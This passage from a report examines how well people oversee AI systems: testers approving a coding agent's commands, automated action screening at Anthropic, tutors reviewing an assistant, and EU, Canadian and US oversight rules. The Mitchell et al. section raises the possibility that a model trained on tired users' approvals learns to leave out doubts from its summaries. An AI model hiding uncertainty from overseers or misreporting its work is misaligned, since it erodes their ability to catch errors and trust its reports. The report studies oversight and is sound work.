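The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. Testers rejected just 5% of the commands that the check missed, a lower rate than they managed overall.

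Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so these rates come from different people. The difference still looks more like inattention than lost skill, since people are unlikely to forget what a dangerous command is within an afternoon.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers whose own data was at risk might have been more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default for many customers. It did not report how many safe commands the testers or the check rejected, so the hit rates may overstate the difference in how well they tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But a hit rate of 13.6% is so low that asking for approval at every step is a weak safeguard. Anthropic still recommends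 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may do this better if they don't have to answer many trivial requests first, though nobody has tested that.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic report found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. The share is more than 40% for people who have used it about 750 times, according to Blockchain News. These experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. The higher interruption rate may reflect better supervision, or only that someone who approves each action can refuse it without interrupting. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026),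 a reprint of Anthropic's report, adds that some of the change may come from people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

### Whether supervision wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage goes beyond tiredness, which a break would fix.

The argument is that agents are too flexible for anyone to list in advance everything they might do, so testing an agent beforehand can't replace supervising it while it runs. But supervisors have to pursue their own goal, judge each step as an expert would and remember what the agent has already done, while information arrives faster than they can read it. They cope by approving steps quickly. Because the agent does the work, they also lose practice at the task, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and at weighing evidence, so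 they come to depend on the agent even more.

Training could then reinforce the problem without any developer intending it, because developers often train models on people's approval. If tired users approve confident summaries more readily than ones that mention doubts, a model trained on their approvals may learn to leave out the doubts, which makes the next approval even less careful.

The evidence for these steps varies. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about careless approvals. The claim about lost skill rests mainly on studies of other kinds of automation and on people's own accounts. Such evidence can be mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility. The loop would be weaker if developers also trained models on independently checked results.

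They propose measures for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them:

| Developers of agents | Deployers |
|---|---|
| Ask users for their own view before showing the agent's | Have staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Require explicit confirmation before consequential actions | Plant known errors in the agent's output |
| Present related actions together for review | Schedule breaks and rotate staff between tasks |
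| Automate checks that need no judgement | Choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output |

Deployers can also test the agent's honesty by asking it to summarise a file they have deleted, or by comparing its account of its work with the raw log. Another sign of trouble is that review time stays the same as the agent's work gets more complex. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance.

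One objection the paper considers is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks people to authorise its actions. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem, but users seldom read explanations closely, and a wrong explanation can mislead them. A third is that safer AI will make supervision unnecessary. The paper answers that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

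The automated check in Claude Code poses a harder challenge, because it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Mitchell and colleagues accept such checks as a supplement to human review, which seems right for agents that do office work. Software can detect a command that deletes a database, but it may not have the information that the office needs the database for a court case next week.

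### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Some of these measures depend on the software that reviewers use. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors in Germany. Students on a statistics course could discuss exercises with an AI assistant, and the tutors read anonymised records of these conversations. Each week, the tutors commented on at least five in which the assistant might have behaved badly or well. The 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, too many for the tutors to follow live.

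The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. In the ninth week, the researchers added several features to the software. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, telling it to explain less and give hints that revealed less. But they did this only once, and tutors still doubted that their work mattered.

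Reviewers who choose their own cases may neglect ordinary ones, so an organisation could assign some cases at random and let reviewers choose the rest.

No software feature could settle what the assistant should do. One tutor realised that they had judged the same thing to be a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that software can show reviewers where they disagree, but that someone responsible for the course has to decide questions such as how much help a student should get. Until then, an organisation can't measure a hit rate, because its reviewers have no shared definition of an error.

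The study measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. The tutors also had only about three weeks with the new features.

### Code at AI companies

AI companies use their own agents on a scale that few other deployers have reached. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports, from the preliminary prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 and that engineers increasingly direct and review its work. In the third quarter, average daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If checking one engineer's daily code took 20 minutes in 2024, it would now take over 15 hours at the same pace.

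Engineers therefore can't be reading all of it as they once might have. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude also reviews code and automates evaluations and safety audits. This allows more checking, but Claude may miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes.

The 90% figure shows who wrote the code, not who evaluated it. As Infobae points out, the filing doesn't define a contribution or specify how much code goes into use without human changes. Google DeepMind reported a different measure in October 2026. According to Decrypt, about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Both figures could be true of the same workplace, since a person can direct and correct a change without typing any of it. Thubron also warns that companies count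 AI-written code in different ways, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*.

The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated system screened every action in advance. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 actions a day, which a team of people could review.

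Harmful actions that the system allowed would be much harder to find. If one in 100,000 allowed actions were harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including one. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on actions that delete data, move money or change who has access to a system.

Staff may eventually be unable to check code by reading it. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* raises the possibility that models will write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

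### AI as an evaluator

Organisations can have AI help with the evaluation, but how well this works depends heavily on the kind of judgement involved. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where nobody can look up the right answer. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing. Because the test is small, the model's true rate could be about ten points higher or lower, so it may have done little better than guessing.

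The researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time before the discussions, and 68% afterwards on judgements they felt strongly about. The figure reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues also removed pairs with similar scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. An employer who asks a single expert to judge open-ended work may therefore get an opinion that another expert would reject. Asking two experts to score the work separately and then discuss their differences would at least expose the misreadings.

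AI did far better on problems with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The organisers initially thought it had failed several more, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions and the model's answers were right.

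A deployer that tests a strong system against an answer key can make the same mistake and record correct outputs as errors. Whenever the system's answer differs from the key, the deployer should recheck both. It should also recheck a few answers that match, in case both are wrong. The physicists had missed their errors when working alone but could confirm them once they had a reason to look again. AI can help reviewers in the same way by pointing to a specific step they can check themselves, which is more useful than a verdict alone.

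Whole research projects are harder for AI than single calculations. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on such projects, and GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was only about 22%. It seldom failed because of a mistake in the physics. More often, it missed key publications, could not explain why the project was worth doing or did not support its argument. As agents get better at calculation, faults like these may make up a larger share of those that remain. Experts often disagree about such faults, and AI evaluators are least reliable at judging them.

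The supply of experts is also a concern. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for new researchers, who learned the field by solving problems like these.

### Proofs that software checks

In mathematics, people can leave most of the checking to software that doesn't rely on AI. A proof assistant such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. The checking code is small enough for specialists to examine closely. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, how long it is or how convincing it sounds. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the problems AI agents have solved. OpenAI published a formal proof with its solution in September 2026.

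People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. A statement that uses natural numbers by mistake may be true for a trivial reason, and the software will accept its proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result applies to a fluid under a smooth outside force, and a reader who overlooks that condition will misunderstand what the agents proved. But reading the statement and its definitions takes far less work than following the proof.

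Little office work is this exact, though parts of it come close. The housing office could have ordinary software recalculate each applicant's income from the payslips and compare it with the legal limit. Staff would check the rule when they set it up and whenever the law changed, instead of checking the arithmetic in 600 letters a day. They would need to check the rule very carefully. Robodebt's software could calculate an average correctly and still produce an unlawful debt, because the fault was in the rule.

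### Choices for a deployer

An organisation that can't check everything an agent does has several options, and it can combine most of them:

| Choice | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller units of work | Tasks that divide into parts with clear results | Each part may be right but not fit the others |
| Outputs that are easy to check | Figures, quotations and code with good tests | Nobody checks what the tests leave out |
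| Thorough review of a sample | Many similar tasks | Most tasks get no review |
| Independent tools | Faults that someone can define precisely | Both tools may make the same mistake |
| Not using the system | Serious harm that nobody could detect in time | The organisation loses any benefits |

The housing office could have the agent convert one building's records to the new database first. Staff would compare these with the old records before letting the agent continue, and if they found a mistake, they would have only one building to review again. They would also need to test the whole database once it was finished, since a tenant who had moved between buildings might now appear twice.

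Two correct formulas can look completely different, so the physicists changed their questions to supply values for the quantities in each formula and ask for a number, which was easier to check. Even then, two of the questions did not specify a convention, and the organisers had to accept more than one answer. The housing office could similarly ask the agent for the number of tenancies and the total rent owed in each building, which staff can compare with the old system. The totals could still match if two errors cancelled each other out.

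Sampling suits work that takes an expert hours to evaluate. Suppose an agent completes 400 jobs a month, 20 of which contain a serious hidden fault. Experts have 80 hours for review and each job takes four, so they can examine 20 jobs chosen at random. They have about a 65% chance of finding at least one fault, but on average they will find only one of the 20 faulty jobs. This helps the organisation learn how reliable the agent is, particularly if it combines several months of results, but does little to protect the people affected by the other 380 jobs.

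A second tool can examine every job, but the office needs to test whether it is independent of the first. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same request to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Their agreement means little if both rely on the same model. To test a pair of tools, the office can plant errors and count how many both miss, as the experiment with Claude Code did for people and software.

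Gaube and colleagues accept that effective human oversight may be impossible in some settings and ask what should happen then. The answer depends partly on how soon people would notice mistakes and whether anyone could undo them. An office can use a forecast of next week's phone calls without knowing how the AI produced it, because it will soon know whether the forecast was right. But if an AI proposes treatment plans that none of a hospital's doctors can assess and whose effects take years to appear, the hospital should not use it unless a well-run trial has shown that similar patients do better with it. Even then, the hospital needs someone who can tell when its own patients differ from those in the trial.

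## What laws and official guidance require

A hospital or housing office can largely decide how much to invest in the staff who review AI output, unless a law sets a minimum. EU, Canadian and US government rules on human oversight of AI are fairly clear that someone must be able to intervene, but much less clear about how good that person must be at spotting errors.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act

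The AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as tools that rank job applicants or assess credit. It divides responsibility for overseeing these systems between the provider and the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

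The system must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is weak protection, as the spacecraft experiment showed with students who had received only a warning.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues consider essential, and "support" could include enough time. But the article doesn't define these words, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. A regulator could use it to object to 1.2 seconds per case, but it would be little help in deciding whether staff need three minutes per case or six.

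Other duties in Article 26 are more concrete. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs may be too little to reveal a slow decline in reviewers' performance. If a deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the national authority and suspend its use. An organisation with poor reviewers will seldom have such a reason, because it will not have noticed the fault.

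### Later dates and a lighter duty on AI literacy

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The regulation itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), blames delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It gives two new dates:

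| New date | Systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as many medical devices |

A European hospital's bleed detector would normally belong to the second group. For that group, the Commission can also limit Article 14, but not Article 26, where a sector's own rules protect people at least as well.

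Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Parliament and Council explain that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

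The amendment removes less than it seems to, because AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, had already advised that the old article did not oblige employers to measure what their staff knew. The old article also concerned general AI literacy, which is not the same as the capacity to evaluate AI. Article 26's stronger requirement for competence is unchanged, but deployers have until at least December 2027 to meet it.

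### The European Data Protection Supervisor's report and checklist

The EDPS's 2025 report on human oversight describes mistaken assumptions behind many oversight arrangements. Some are about the reviewer, such as the belief that reviewers know what to do, have the authority to do it and want to reduce risk. The Basque, Ofqual and Robodebt cases in earlier sections illustrate these. Others concern the system, or how people and systems work together:

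| Mistaken assumption | Why it fails | The report's example |
|---|---|---|
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise that a case is beyond it | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| A decision is not automated if a person makes the final choice | The person may simply accept the recommendation | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's predictions of reoffending |
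| People and machines make up for each other's weaknesses | They can also combine their weaknesses | Boeing 737 MAX pilots had too little training on a system that could push the plane's nose down |
| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice with simple explanations led to poorer choices of antidepressant |
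| Reviewers will make up for a weak system | Its errors may be subtle, and reviewers may be short of time | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable treatments that many doctors felt unable to challenge |

These examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The Durham case is also ambiguous, because officers may have followed the tool when they agreed with it. The EDPS still draws a useful conclusion, that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself.

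The checklist of May 2026 for EU institutions is guidance, not law, and the EDPS warns against using it as a formal test of compliance. Besides the training, planted errors and power to halt a system covered earlier, it includes:

- a maximum workload for each shift, with no other tasks during oversight work
- "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions
- rotation between tasks, and periodic tests of staff without the system
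- regular reports to management on how many errors staff detect and how often they override the system
- training on oversight for senior managers
- independent audits that cover the operators as well as the software.

This document comes closer than any other in this section to the organisational conditions that the research supports. But it sets no workload limit, test frequency or pass mark, so an institution could say it runs unaided tests after giving a single easy one. It also omits the false-alarm rate, and a detection rate can mislead without it.

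### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's rules on automated decision-making bind federal departments. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that they cover administrative decisions that are fully or partly automated, such as those on benefits or entry to the country. A system is therefore still covered when an official signs off on the final decision.

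In Canada, a department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. The department must publish the result and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires systems to allow human intervention where appropriate, and an appendix sets out what this means at each level.

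In the directive's original 2019 version, the levels worked like this:

| Level of impact | Human review | Staff training |
|---|---|---|
| I | System may decide alone | None required |
| II | System may decide alone | Documentation on the system |
| III | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses |
| IV | A person makes the final decision | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify that staff completed them |

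It makes sense to ask for more training where a mistake would do more harm. But even at the highest level, the department only had to verify that people attended the training, not their ability afterwards. The trial in Pakistan showed that physicians can still be misled after completing a course.

### The US government's rules for its own agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

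Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and let affected people appeal. They must provide human oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe. They must also give operators "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight", with training specific to the system. This requirement is more precise than the AI Act's "necessary" training. But each agency decides how often to train people, and the memorandum does not specify what the assessment should measure, so a short quiz might be enough.

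Agencies can avoid these practices in three ways. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, encouraged agencies to consider that last possibility. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM generally does not consider an AI output a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting it. OMB had written that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OPM responds that oversight alone does not keep a use from being high-impact, but an independent review gives the decision a justification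 separate from the AI output.

According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, this can cover AI that screens résumés, if the official reviews the underlying record and does not rely solely on the AI's summary. If 400 people apply for a job and each application takes six minutes to review properly, reviewing them all takes 40 hours, so the AI saves little time. Reading only the 30 that the AI ranks highest takes three hours, but the decision on the other 370 is then based on the AI's ranking, because nobody has reviewed their applications.

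Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed OPM's clearer instructions but told FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without an agency classifying it as high-impact. The EDPS would presume the opposite, at least where officials rely heavily on the tool's recommendation.

### Evidence on compliance

The AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force, so compliance with them cannot yet be audited. In the US, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the AI. Some of the best public evidence on whether they did is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which journalists contacted 28 agencies.

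The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 high-impact uses, including AI that helps review colonoscopies and breast examinations. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some uses as not high-impact. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted an update.

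Agencies may have legitimate reasons to reclassify a tool. One of the tools the Energy Department reclassified was Microsoft's general office assistant, which might not be the basis for any important decision. But agencies make these judgements themselves, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that they differ widely in how many uses they call high-impact. Most of the roughly 3,600 uses they disclosed for 2025 were still in pilots or earlier stages. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller agencies may struggle to build their own compliance systems.

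The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that OMB's AI guidance fully addressed two of ten privacy challenges and partly addressed the rest (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). One gap was how to evaluate and audit systems that process sensitive data. These findings concern the content of the guidance, not whether agencies follow it.

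Even a perfect compliance record would not show whether staff can evaluate the AI they use. An inventory can show that a hospital trained its doctors to use colonoscopy software, but not how many growths they find when the software is off.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can make matters worse by giving agencies and the public a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt a flawed system that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

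OPM's advice on hiring shows how this could happen. If an agency relies on an official's review to keep a tool out of the high-impact category, the minimum practices no longer require it to test the tool or to train and assess the official. It might do so anyway, but the rule lets it assume that the review works.

Green's first claim is too sweeping, because people's ability to oversee a system depends on the task and the conditions. The radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial worked well with AI, while the testers who approved a coding agent's commands missed most of the dangerous ones. The second claim still holds, since a rule can create false security whenever it relies on reviewers being competent without requiring anyone to check that they are.

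An obvious response is to test how well human oversight performs. The EDPS describes proposals by Laux, including one to publish the results of such tests. Testing staff is already mandatory for EU airport screeners and American reactor operators. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both arguments to public review before adopting the system.

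The first of those requirements matters because testing reviewers cannot replace it. Robodebt's staff could have scored perfectly on a test of finding arithmetic errors while the scheme continued to demand payment of unlawful debts.

### Keeping competence up, and proving it

Compared with the conditions in earlier sections, the binding rules have most to say about training and authority, and least about review time and continued practice:

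| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | US minimum practices | EDPS checklist (guidance only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "Necessary" training | Periodic and specific to the system | Onboarding and exercises based on known failures |
| Review time | No figure | No figure | A maximum workload, set by the institution |
| Authority | Override or stop the system | "Suitable" intervention | Override or halt without reprisal |
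| Warnings | Inform the provider and authority, suspend use | Feedback from users and the public | Escalation procedure with a tie-breaker |
| Practice without AI | None specified | None specified | Unaided tests |
| Proof that staff catch errors | None specified | "Assessment", with no stated content | Planted errors and detection rates |

Article 26 can reasonably be read as requiring competence for as long as a reviewer does the job. But it sets no interval for checking that competence and, unlike the rules for pilots and reactor operators, no minimum amount of recent practice.

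A legal pass mark would be difficult to design. Suppose a rule required deployers to show, with 95% confidence, that their reviewers catch more than half of a specified kind of error. The reviewers would have to catch 59 errors in a test with 100 planted errors, or 15 in a test with 20. A team that really catches 60% of such errors would pass the larger test about 62% of the time, but the smaller one only 13% of the time. Small organisations would fail mostly because their tests were small. The rule would also need a limit on false alarms, and someone independent would have to choose the errors so that they weren't too easy to catch.

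A regulator could avoid some of this by requiring deployers to run the test and disclose the result, without setting a pass mark at first. Small organisations that use the same tool could pool their results. Neither change requires knowing exactly how fast skills fade, which nobody knows yet.

Until regulators specify what evidence they want, deployers will tend to offer whatever they already have. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams asked to document human oversight under Article 26 often point to an organisation chart. The chart lists who is responsible for catching errors, but planting errors for those people to find and testing them without AI assistance would show whether they can do it. Deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems have until December 2027 to start collecting these results.
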